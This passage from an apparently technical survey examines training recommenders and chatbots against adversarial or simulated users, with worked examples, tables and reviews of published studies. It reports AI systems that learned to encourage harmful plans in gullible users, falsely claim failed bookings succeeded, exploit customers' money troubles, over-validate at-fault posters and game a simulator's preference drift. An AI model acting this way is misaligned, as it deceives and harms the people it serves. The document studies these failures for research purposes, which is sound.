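where a smaller η means a more random user. Suppose a page shows two items worth 2 and 1. At η = 1, the user clicks one of them 91% of the time. At η = 0, the user picks blindly among the two items and clicking nothing, so the figure falls to 67%. If both items are bad, worth −2 each, the same change raises the click rate from 21% to 67%. Unlike with adherence, the worst value of η depends on the recommender, and a simulator with too much noise overstates how well a bad recommender does.

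Boredom can be a number b that the model subtracts from an item's reward for each of the last ten items that was on the same topic. Drift can be a number δ, the fraction of the remaining distance that a user's taste moves towards a topic each time the system shows it.

With only three parameters, the developer may not need a neural network as the adversary. Ten values of each parameter give 1,000 simulated users, and the developer can run the recommender with all of them and take the lowest average reward. This avoids the risk that a trained adversary fails to find the minimum, although the result is still limited by the spacing between values and the noise in the averages.

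The three ranges shouldn't be set independently, however. Suppose each range stops at a value that only 5% of users exceed. If the traits are unrelated, only one user in 8,000 exceeds all three limits, yet the adversary can play a user at all three limits in every session. If the traits are related, there may be no such users. A plausible set that follows the joint distribution of the three traits would be smaller and more realistic.

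### A recommender that profits from exaggerated drift

Take a video app whose reward is minutes watched. The user watches cooking clips for 5 minutes each, and this never changes. The user watches a gaming clip for 10x minutes, where x is the taste for gaming. It starts at 0.2, and after each gaming clip it becomes

x + δ(1 − x)

In the simulator, δ is 0.2, and the user watches the second gaming clip for 3.6 minutes. Real users, whose δ is 0.02, watch it for 2.16 minutes. The table shows the total for a 20-clip session.

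| Drift speed δ | Only cooking clips | Only gaming clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 0.02 (real users) | 100 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 0.05 | 100 minutes | 97 minutes |
| 0.20 (simulator) | 100 minutes | 160 minutes |

Training with the simulator favors the recommender that games it. Watch time rises by 60 minutes in the simulator but falls by 33 minutes among real users. The recommender has learned to give up watch time early on to change users' tastes and gain more later, but real users' tastes mostly don't change this way.

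If an adversary can choose δ between 0.01 and 0.2, it picks 0.01 against the gaming recommender. This gives a worst-case value of 54 minutes, so training selects cooking. The upper end of the range doesn't affect this choice, so a developer who badly overestimates the fastest drift still gets the right recommender, provided the range also includes slow drift.

Training on regret does depend on the upper end of the range of δ. If these are the only two recommenders, cooking has a regret of 60 minutes at δ = 0.2 and gaming has a regret of 46 minutes at δ = 0.01, so minimising the maximum regret selects gaming and reopens the loophole. The loophole closes only if the developer can rule out drift much faster than 0.05.

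The worst-case recommender also serves any users who really do have a δ of 0.2 poorly, because it never introduces them to something they would come to watch for twice as long. Whether a system should earn reward for changing people's tastes at all is a separate question about manipulation.

### Estimating the ranges from logs

A developer could fit the three numbers to groups of similar users, month by month, and keep the region that contains most of the fits. There seem to be no published ranges of this kind for boredom or drift.

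Choice noise is hard to estimate from clicks alone because only the product ηr appears in the formula, so a decisive user can't be distinguished from one with strong tastes. Chen and colleagues set η to 1, so the learned rewards include any difference in η between users. To get a range for η, a developer would first have to fix the scale of the rewards, for example by using one reward function for everyone.

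Drift is even harder to estimate from logs, because recommenders tend to show gaming clips to people whose interest in gaming is already growing. In the logs, these people see more gaming clips and then watch them for longer, which looks like fast drift even if the clips had no effect on their interest. A simulator fitted to such logs could easily have a δ that is too high. *Session-Level Dynamic Ad Load Optimization using Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) describes related confounding at Meta, where the ads in earlier sessions affect both users' later behaviour and the system's later decisions. Its method reduces this confounding by including the system's earlier decisions in the state.

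Random recommendations would remove this source of bias, because growing interest could no longer cause the exposure. For *Virtual-Taobao*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2018) collected data this way by showing randomly chosen rankings to some customers of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. That works for a shopping session, but drift may take months to measure, and Chen and colleagues point out that people soon abandon a service whose recommendations look random.

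### A min-max game that produces imitation

The user model of Chen and colleagues comes from a game with an adversary, but the recommender isn't one of the players. One player is the user model φ, which gives the probability of each click. The other is a reward function r, which estimates how much a user with a given click history would enjoy each item. Training on recorded clicks solves

min_r max_φ { E_φ[ Σ_t r(s_t, a_t) ] − R(φ)/η } − Σ_t r(s_t, a_t*)

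where s_t is the user's history, a_t is the model's click and a_t* is the real one. The term R(φ) discourages the model from always making the same choice. The user model picks clicks that earn a high reward, and the reward function adjusts so that real clicks earn more than modelled ones. It therefore works as a discriminator, and the user model improves by becoming harder to tell from real users.

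With the usual choice of R (the sum of φ ln φ over the items), the game disappears. The best user model then follows the click formula above, and its part of the objective at each page is

(1/η) · ln Σ_a exp(ηr(s_t, a))

Subtracting the reward of the real click leaves −1/η times the log of the probability that the formula gives to that click, so minimising the result is ordinary maximum likelihood. In the earlier example with items worth 2 and 1, a user who clicks the better item has a click probability of 0.665 and contributes ln(e² + e + 1) − 2 = −ln 0.665 = 0.41. With other choices of R, training remains an adversarial game. One of these choices predicted clicks better on data from the review site Yelp, but the adversary's purpose is still to help the model imitate real users.

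The model's top prediction was right more often than the best competitor's on Last.fm listening records (24.1% against 21.4%), but less often on YooChoose shopping data (52.9% against 61.3%).

Chen and colleagues then trained recommenders with the user model and tested them on 1,000 simulated users fitted to separate records from a news platform. With five articles per page, reinforcement learning reached a click rate of 0.77. A recommender that showed the articles the same user model rated most likely to get a click reached 0.71, and one based on the strongest rival user model reached 0.65. Planning ahead evidently helped, but the learned reward function may not have, because a version trained on plain rewards of +1 and −1 reached 0.78. They did not test the recommenders online. The test users probably came from the same kind of model as the training users, so both would share any flaw in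 how that model represents changing tastes.

### Virtual Taobao's limit on the agent

Shi, Yu and colleagues tested their recommender on real customers. Their simulator, Virtual Taobao, generates a customer with a search request, and the search engine ranks the products. The customer then buys, turns the page or leaves, and the engine receives a reward of 1 for each purchase. Like Chen and colleagues, they trained the simulated customers against a discriminator. They trained an imitation of the search engine at the same time so that the customers would respond sensibly to more than one engine.

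Adversarial training seems to have helped the simulator stay useful for longer. The researchers trained a search policy in a simulator built from one day's data, then tested it in simulators built from data collected a day, a week and a month later. Its advantage over random ranking shrank more slowly than that of a policy trained with customers simulated by plain imitation. In the one-month test, the policy trained with plain imitation did worse than random ranking.

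Even so, a strong learning algorithm overfitted. The simulator was most accurate when the new policy resembled the old one, but a similar policy can't improve much. Shi, Yu and colleagues wanted to penalise distance from the old policy, which in practice is often unavailable. They noticed instead that most past actions, which are vectors of numbers, had a small length ‖a‖, and changed the reward to

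r′ = r / (1 + ρ · max(‖a‖ − μ, 0))

with ρ = 1 and μ = 0.01. A purchase after an action of length 0.01 still earns 1, but after an action of length 1.01 it earns 0.5. The longer action has to sell twice as often to be worth taking.

Unlike an adversarial user, this "action norm constraint" leaves the simulator's flaws in place and discourages the agent from taking actions that are likely to encounter them. It takes little computation and needs no second model, but length is a crude measure. Two short vectors can point in opposite directions and produce very different rankings, and the agent can still exploit flaws that short actions reach.

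On the real site, policies trained with the constraint always produced higher sales value and volume than those trained without it. In separate comparisons with two supervised methods, customers bought something on 10.1% of the pages ranked by the constrained policy, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% of the pages ranked by the supervised methods. The gains are small, but they come from real purchases, and few methods for training against simulated users have shown such gains.

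The test provides little evidence about drift, though. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises Virtual Taobao because the engine's actions have no effect on the customer's next round of actions. An agent trained in a simulator without drift can't exploit an exaggerated drift rate, but it also can't learn to keep users from getting bored.

### Pessimism without an opponent

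Many recent recommenders are trained on a fixed model of users fitted to logs. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *DARLR*, explain that this training favours items that the model overestimates, which then disappoint users. Suppose 1,000 videos are equally good and the model's errors have a standard deviation of one minute. The highest estimate will be about 3.2 minutes too high.

The common remedy subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If r̂ is the estimated reward and P measures how unsure the model is, the agent trains on

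r̂ − λP

Subtracting λP from each item's reward has the same effect as an adversary that can lower each reward by up to λP, since that adversary would always lower it by the full amount. The developer therefore gets the adversary's effect without training one.

Like other cautious methods, the penalty also makes the agent recommend popular items even more, because they have more data and therefore less uncertainty. *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) identifies this problem and redesigns the penalty to counter it.

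DARLR keeps revising both r̂ and P during training. A second agent, the selector, picks reference users who resemble the current user but differ from one another, and the recommender uses them to correct its estimates. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on four datasets. However, the selector helps the recommender rather than opposing it, because part of the selector's reward is r̂, so it gains when the recommender appears to do well.

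### Fake profiles and perturbed inputs

In recommender research, "adversarial robustness" usually refers to attacks on the system's data. *Robust Recommender System* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) defines a robust recommender as one whose performance changes little when its training data change by a limited amount. The changes may come from attackers who add fake users or alter product information, or from ordinary noise such as accidental clicks and gift purchases.

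Fake-profile attacks use fake users to change what other people see, and the fake users' own satisfaction doesn't matter. These attacks are easy to confuse with adversarial users because both have to look human and do damage. In *Adversarial Recommendation*, Christakopoulou and Banerjee (2018) first trained a network, using a discriminator, to generate film ratings that resembled real people's. They then adjusted the fake ratings step by step to harm the recommender, for example by lowering a film's predicted score among people who hadn't rated it, while keeping the overall distribution of ratings realistic.

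An attacker can also alter the recommender's input while it is running, giving it a wrong description of a user who hasn't changed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Dynamic Recommender Systems*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) make small changes to the state to reduce the recommender's total reward as much as possible. Attacking only a third to a half of the steps did damage comparable to attacking every step.

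| Adversary | What it controls | What the recommender should do |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case plausible user | Its own reactions to the items | Serve it better |
| Fake profile | Ratings in the training data | Discount it |
| Perturbed input | The recommender's description of the user | Detect the change or resist its effect |

A filter that removes suspicious profiles could also remove real people with unusual tastes, the people a worst-case user is meant to represent.

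*A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) divides the field's min-max games into those for security and those that learn to imitate data. A worst-case but plausible simulated user fits neither group, because it opposes the recommender like an attacker but must behave like the people in the data. The survey cites a result in which worst-case changes to a recommender's parameters lowered its ranking quality by 21.2%, while random changes lowered it by 1.6%. If the same pattern holds for simulated users, randomly varied personas could miss most of the failures that a search for worst-case users would find.

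### Distributionally robust recommenders

Distributionally robust optimisation comes closer to the idea of a plausible set. It looks for the choice that does best under the least favourable probability distribution in a set around the data. *Distributionally robust optimization for recommendation selection* (Yanagi, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) defines the set by moments, which are summary statistics such as means and variances. On three ratings datasets, its method chose more diverse lists than existing models at the same accuracy, and took a few seconds per user. A more diverse list makes sense, because five similar films would all disappoint a user whose taste had been estimated wrongly.

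In that method the user never reacts to the list. Other work in this line also concerns shifts in the data. For example, *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests recommenders under changes in item popularity, time and exposure. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) does include a user who answers questions, but the user's tastes stay fixed. The system has only a set of possible tastes that includes the user's. It chooses questions to improve its eventual recommendation, then picks the item with the best worst-case value or the smallest worst-case regret.

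Some recent methods train against an opponent that isn't a user. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Diverse and Novel Recommendations* (2025) describes one in which the policy is trained against its critic. The resulting policy provably outperforms the one that collected the data, but it can recommend only items that appear in that data.

The closest example of a worst-case user is in work by Liu, Xu and colleagues at Meta. Their agent decides whether a session gets a low or a high number of ads, and its reward is advertising income plus a weighted measure of engagement. Because users' behaviour changes over time, the researchers treat the problem as a robust Markov decision process, in which the plausible transition rules are those within a distance δ of the rules in the logs (this δ is unrelated to drift speed).

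Liu, Xu and colleagues scored each method by how well it picks sessions where extra ads bring in the most income for the least lost engagement. On production data, the robust agent scored 5% higher than the same kind of agent without robustness, and 25% higher than a method based on causal prediction. These figures imply that ordinary reinforcement learning scored about 19% higher than causal prediction, so robustness accounts for the smaller part of the 25% gain. Tests on live traffic showed a double-digit improvement in the trade-off between ads and engagement, but they report this for the whole framework, so it isn't evidence for robustness in particular.

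The set limits each transition separately, so its worst case can again be an inconsistent person who tolerates ads in one session and hates them in the next. The guarantee also covers the weighted sum, so high advertising income can make up for low engagement.

No recommender published in 2025 or 2026 appears to train a plausible user as its opponent, although one may exist. The three-parameter user is therefore untested as a training method. Testing finished recommenders would be an easier start. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that realistic user models are at least as hard to build as good recommenders, but that deliberately extreme users can reveal the range of a recommender's behaviour. A developer could run the gaming recommender with a user whose tastes never change. Watch time would be 40 minutes instead of 160, which would strongly suggest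 that the recommender's success depends on drift in users' tastes.

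## Resistant users, susceptible users and manipulation

In the games described so far, the adversary's reward usually rises as the agent's falls, so it simulates users who are hard to please. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward never simulates susceptible users, because the agent can easily sell them the warranty or keep them watching, and gets a high reward even if they end up worse off.

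### Two agents with the same worst case

This example uses invented figures to compare two agents, A and B, on their reward and on the user's welfare, meaning how much better or worse off the conversation leaves the user.

| | Reward, resistant users | Welfare, resistant users | Reward, susceptible users | Welfare, susceptible users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B (manipulates) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

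The reward-minimising adversary plays a resistant user against both agents, and both score 0.5. The lower-bound argument for worst-case training holds for both, but it concerns only reward, so it gives no reason to prefer A.

If a fraction s of users are susceptible, A's average reward is 0.5 + 0.1s and B's is 0.5 + 0.4s, so B has the higher average reward whenever any users are susceptible. A has the higher average welfare, but with 2% susceptible users the figures are 0.502 for A and 0.474 for B, a difference a developer could easily overlook. B's average welfare stays positive until 38% of users are susceptible.

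Training on regret is worse still. If A and B are the only possible agents, B has zero regret with every user, while A has a regret of 0.3 with susceptible users because it doesn't exploit them. Minimising the maximum regret therefore selects B.

### An adversary that minimises welfare

W(π, u) is the average welfare of user u after dealing with policy π. An adversary that minimises W instead of V reveals the harm B does. It plays a resistant user against A, which scores 0.5, and a susceptible user against B, which scores −0.8.

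That is enough for testing a finished agent, but training also requires a change to the agent's reward. If the reward is still only V, a welfare-minimising adversary gives the agent extra practice with users who are susceptible to manipulation, and each update favours B, whose reward is 0.9, over A, whose reward is 0.6. One remedy is to have the agent maximise V + W and the adversary minimise the same sum. The worst-case sum is then 1.0 for A and 0.1 for B.

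Welfare also needs a baseline, so W should measure the change that the agent causes. Otherwise the adversary can play someone who has just lost their job and would feel terrible whatever the agent said, just as it can play a user who refuses everything.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can produce agents like B. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from LLMs playing users. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people tempted by, for example, drugs or theft. In another, it tried to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see.

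When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged the harmful plans of its therapy users and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. The researchers then divided the therapy users into gullible ones, who gave good ratings for encouragement, and independent ones, who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving the others appropriate advice. It identified the gullible users from notes on their background, even when the notes didn't call them gullible.

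The training method may partly explain how so few users had so much influence. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) describes each round as sampling 160 conversations and learning from only the ten best and ten worst. About three of the 160 would involve gullible users. If those three received the top ratings, they would make up nearly a third of the good examples.

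Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data hardly reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety benchmarks. Having another LLM remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot began to talk customers out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather. On standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% gullible users looked no different from the original.

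All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose what ratings the gullible ones would give. They concede that this feedback doesn't represent most people, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority. Their argument seems reasonable for therapy, where some people want permission. It is harder to accept in a third setting, where users who took up a harmful habit always had a good experience. The researchers call that outcome unrealistic.

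### When the agent can't tell who is susceptible

In the example, B manipulates susceptible users without changing how it treats anyone else, so it has to be able to tell the two groups apart. Later experiments tested how much this ability matters.

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on versions of three of these settings in which half the users were gullible. In the therapy setting, larger models exploited gullible users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation). Larger models exploited gullible users more when they had to infer gullibility from the user's writing style, with correlations of 0.81 for advice on harmful habits and 0.72 for political questions. Further tests showed that this reversal was due partly to the chatbot's assigned role and partly to how openly the prompt signalled gullibility. Finding that a larger model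 is safer in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will be safer in another.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agent can't see which users want validation. It uses the training environment from *RLVER* (2025), which rewards a chatbot according to a simulated user's emotional reaction. Training in that environment brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to the best models at empathetic conversation. In *RLVER*, 24.6% of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang, Xie and colleagues varied this share from 0% to 50%, then showed each trained model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In half of the posts, the forum had judged the writer at fault.

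The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. This figure rose by about 3 percentage points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seekers in training. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Averaged over the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, the increase was 11 points for at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request. The models still distinguished at-fault posters from the others as well as before, but they had become more likely to tell posters in both groups that they weren't in the wrong.

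When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the models mostly targeted users who said they wanted validation. They sided with at least 96% of these posters, whether or not the posters were at fault, and with a smaller share of the at-fault posters who stated other goals.

This matters for adversarial users because a lowered bar also affects people who dislike it. A reward-minimising adversary could play someone who marks the agent down for empty reassurance, and Zhang, Xie and colleagues suggest adding users who reward being challenged. But training can reinforce challenging people only if the agent tries it, and in these runs it rarely did. During training, its endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on their behaviour rose from 71% to 92%. However, if the agent can identify susceptible users, it can treat resistant ones well, and an adversary that plays only resistant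 users will find nothing wrong.

Real conversations often contain the clues a model needs to identify susceptible users. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) told 15 LLMs to steer customers toward an option the model wouldn't otherwise recommend, such as a $150 airline voucher instead of a $420 refund. They compared customers who mentioned a vulnerability with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. Twelve of the models used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument for the worse option. Across the nine open models, the rate of such arguments rose by 10.4 points when customers said "money is extremely tight" and by 6.7 points when they said they felt very anxious. Customers who said they didn't understand the subject heard slightly fewer such arguments than those who said they did. These models had no special training in manipulation,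 so reinforcement learning could build on an ability they already have.

### Recommenders that change what people want

A recommender can manipulate people by changing their tastes, as the gaming recommender did with its fast-drifting simulated users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to detect this before deployment.

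They represent a user's preferences at time t as a vector u_t and an item as a vector x_t, so that engagement is the product u_tᵀx_t. To assess a recommender, they take the items that the user chose under it and score them again with the preferences the user would have had otherwise:

Σ_t x_tᵀ u_t^safe

u^safe can be either the user's starting preferences or the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations, which stand in for having no recommender. In the video-app example, the fast-drifting user's 160 minutes of gaming clips are worth only 40 when judged by the user's starting preferences, less than the cooking clips.

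Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who are easier to engage when they hold certain preferences, because those preferences make their choices more predictable. They trained three recommenders. The first maximised immediate engagement, the second used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement, and the third used reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of engagement and the two other scores.

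| | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Scored by starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Scored by preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing nearly everyone's preferences into the same narrow region. What its users watched had slightly negative value to them when measured by their initial preferences. Adding the two scores to the objective prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

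These results assume full knowledge of how preferences change. When the researchers learned a user model from logs and trained the recommender with it, the true totals were 15.52 with the extra scores and 3.36 without. The learned model's estimates still ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the total without the extra scores was 7.17, more than twice the true value. A recommender can therefore exploit errors in a welfare estimate much as it exploits errors in a simulated user.

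The simulation was also designed so that the recommender would benefit from shifting users' preferences. The safe preferences are debatable, because a random mix of clips would pull a fast-drifting user towards gaming anyway, and a happily acquired taste for jazz would count as a warning sign. Carroll and colleagues accept this, and treat a large shift as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of harm.

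### Who could measure welfare?

Users' ratings are the easiest feedback to collect, but manipulation can raise them. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a production chatbot, reports that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The chatbot's developers decided not to train it directly on models that predict such ratings.

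Users' later behaviour is harder to fake. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several user behaviours over different periods, so that a developer can notice when one improves at the expense of another and penalise that trade-off. But coming back every day may be a sign of dependence, so someone still has to decide which behaviours count as good. The wait before measuring behaviour also has to be long enough, because *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that the effects of manipulative messages could still be present a week later.

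For some decisions, welfare can be partly calculated from the money involved. A customer who is short of money and takes the $150 voucher instead of the $420 refund is probably $270 worse off. When no such calculation is possible, Jiang and colleagues use the option that the same model recommends when it has no sales goal as the benchmark. This benchmark is easy to obtain, but the model's advice may be bad even without a sales goal.

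Experts can judge conversations in which the harm is less obvious. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues come close to building a welfare-minimising adversary in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026). Their system, SIM-VAIL, has an LLM play a user with one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting permission for something risky. SIM-VAIL instructs the LLM to stay in character while drawing a harmful response from the chatbot. Another LLM scores the chatbot's behaviour on 13 mental-health risks.

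Across 810 conversations, nine chatbots scored highest for concerning behaviour with simulated users who had symptoms of psychosis or mania, and scores rose as conversations went on. Scores were lower with healthy simulated users who had the same six aims, so the danger depended partly on the user's condition as well as their requests. Some of the harm came from validation and empathy, which a satisfaction score would reward.

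SIM-VAIL prompts its adversary instead of training it. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) goes a little further with a simulated patient that adapts during the conversation, focusing its pressure on any weakness the chatbot has already shown. Both systems test chatbots but don't train them.

It is doubtful that LLM judges' scores are good enough to train on. Twenty-seven clinicians rated individual exchanges from SIM-VAIL, and their ratings correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.49. Clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated with each other at only 0.41, so the judge does about as well as another clinician would. That is acceptable for comparing averages over hundreds of conversations, but in training, an agent would have thousands of chances to find harmful replies that the judge scores as harmless.

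The companies that train and deploy agents may also benefit from a lenient measure, which is an argument for outside auditors. Jiang and colleagues tested what an auditor could detect from the conversation alone. Classifiers trained for the purpose distinguished exploitative sales pitches from ordinary ones with 79% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. General-purpose LLM judges averaged at most 62%. The classifiers did worse on vulnerabilities that weren't in their training data. A welfare-minimising adversary would tend to end up playing users with those vulnerabilities, and the classifiers would be more likely to miss the harm.

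### Does practice with resisters produce a better manipulator?

Training against resistant users should remove tricks that work only on gullible simulated users, and there is evidence that many are gullible. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a persuasion method succeeded with 89% to 100% of the simulated users in three existing benchmarks, but with 37% of simulated users whose attitudes came from detailed personal experiences. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so gullibility may not explain the whole gap. Still, training on the easier users would give an agent little incentive to find out why a user objects.

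An agent that learns to overcome simulated users' objections may also overcome real people's objections, including sound ones. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on simulated users with four kinds of resistance, such as a firmly held belief or a dislike of being told what to do. Pressure and repeated arguments make these users more resistant. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best of five untrained models, some of them much larger.

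Both sides could cite this result. The agent improved with users who punish pressure, which suggests that it learned something better than pressure. But its reward came from whether the user agreed, a judge's score for strategy, and three questions put to the simulated user after each turn: whether the persuader understands the user's worries, whether it is persuasive, and whether the user has become more open to the proposal. None of the questions covers whether the proposal is good for the user. MASP's agent persuaded both easy and hard simulated users more often than its rivals did, and its reward also had no term for user welfare. *MIMESIS* warns that higher reward does not guarantee benefit to users, particularly in persuasion.

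Simulated resistance may not resemble human resistance. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model persuaded real people 66% of the time, compared with 45% for human persuaders, often in ways that would not have moved a simulated target that reasoned perfectly. An agent trained only against such a target might drop appeals that work on people and become less persuasive. If it kept those appeals and also learned to answer objections, it would become more persuasive.

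A trial with real people could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would train three agents from the same model with the same reward, one with an easy simulated user, one with a fixed resistant user and one with an adversarial user. Each agent would then recommend options to randomly assigned participants, half of them good for the participant and half bad. Participants would have small sums of money at stake and would receive a full explanation afterwards.

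Suppose the agent trained with the easy user gets 50% of participants to accept good options and 30% to accept bad ones. If practice with resistant users mainly teaches an agent to give good reasons, the other agents might reach 65% and 30%. If it makes agents more persuasive regardless of an option's merits, the figures might be 65% and 45%. The acceptance rate for good options, which is close to what most persuasion benchmarks measure, would be the same in both cases. The researchers would also have to check the agents' claims for invented facts.

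The average could still fail to reveal an agent like B. If 2% of people are susceptible, a trial with 1,000 participants includes about 20 of them, split between three agents. Recruiting more susceptible people raises ethical problems and may not be possible, since *When LLMs Manipulate* suggests that susceptibility depends on the situation and isn't necessarily a fixed trait. Researchers could instead randomly vary the situation, for example by giving some participants a short deadline, and compare how much each agent gains on the bad options when people are under pressure.

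## What transfers from simulated users to people

Adversarial training is one of three ways to stop an agent from depending on a simulated user's flaws. A developer can also make the simulated user more realistic, or train the agent with many different simulated users. The important test for all three is how well the agent performs with users not used in training, and ideally with people.

### The same assistant, trained with four simulated users

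*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, by Suh, Raj and colleagues at UC Berkeley, comes closest to a controlled comparison, although it has no adversarial user. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model several times by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. All four simulated users ran on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

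- Plain role-play, where a prompt tells the model to act as a person with a given aim.
- Role-play that opens with a real person's first message.
- Role-play with a persona drawn at random for each conversation, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers.
- A version fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI's older chatbots.

Two LLM judges scored each conversation from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average of their scores. The judges had access to the user's goal, which the assistant had to infer from the conversation.

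The researchers then paired each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. One was a second fine-tuned user that no assistant had trained with, built from conversations with different chatbots in a different period. They also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the last reply and other LLM judges check it against about 11 requirements. The table shows gains over the untrained assistant, with the judges' scores rescaled to 0 to 100.

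| Simulated user in training | Gain with that user | Gain with the unseen fine-tuned user | WildBench wins over untrained assistant | Wins over untrained assistant with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 20.0 | 11.9 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real first message | 23.5 | 13.6 | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-play, random personas | 20.7 | 15.7 | 61.3% | not tested |
| Fine-tuned on WildChat | 21.6 | 21.7 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

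Every assistant gained between 20 and 24 points with the simulated user used in its training, so those scores alone give a developer little reason to prefer one assistant over another. With the unseen user, the assistant trained on plain role-play kept about three fifths of its gain, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user kept all of it.

Training with personas worked better than training with plain role-play. But in a direct comparison on WildBench, the persona-trained assistant won only 51.0% of the time against an assistant trained with a partner that used real first messages, which is indistinguishable from a tie. A persona changes a model's instructions but leaves its tendencies mostly intact, so different personas may share the same weakness.

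WildBench somewhat favours the fine-tuned user because its conversations also come from WildChat, though not from the part used for training. The results with people are therefore more convincing.

### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 participants online and gave each a writing task (a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement). Two anonymous assistants answered side by side for at least five turns. At every turn the participant chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer.

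People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulated user to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8), and to the one trained on plain role-play in 57.3% (53.4 to 61.1). The assistant trained on plain role-play won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained one (46.5 to 54.9), so although training had raised its score by 20 points, it was not measurably better for people.

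This is good evidence that realism in the simulated user can carry over to human preferences. The effect is modest, though, and the choice of tasks may have made it larger than it would be on others. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over plain role-play was greatest in creative writing (12.9 points on the checklists), and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The side-by-side design may have made the effect smaller, because each assistant often had to continue a conversation that the other had partly written. This would hide some of the harm an assistant does when its own mistakes accumulate.

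The trial also leaves out both of realism's rivals. It had no assistant trained with random personas and none trained with an adversarial user.

### A bigger simulated user is not always a better one

To test whether plain role-play fails because the model playing the user is too weak, Suh and colleagues repeated the persona training with newer Qwen models of 14 and 32 billion parameters as the user. The resulting assistants met 57.5% and 59.2% of the WildBench requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original, and none of the differences was significant.

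Larger fine-tuned simulated users did produce better assistants. Those trained with simulated users of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements. The larger simulated users also predicted held-out human messages better. The researchers suggest that a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write, whereas a stronger prompted model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person.

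The starting point therefore matters for an adversarial user too, because a KL penalty keeps the adversary close to it.

### What a held-out simulator can and can't detect

Most researchers can't afford a human trial, so they test an agent on simulated users that took no part in its training. LOGIGEN's switch from DeepSeek-V3.2 to GPT-4.1 was a test of this kind. To see what it detects, split the agent's excess with the test simulator into two parts:

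V(π, test simulator) = V(π, people) + shared(π) + own(π)

Here shared(π) comes from flaws that the training and test simulators share, and own(π) comes from flaws that only the test simulator has. Training can raise shared(π) just as it raises real ability, but it cannot directly raise own(π), because the agent never encounters those flaws in training. A held-out test therefore reveals when an agent has exploited flaws specific to its training simulator, but exploiting flaws that both simulators share still raises its score.

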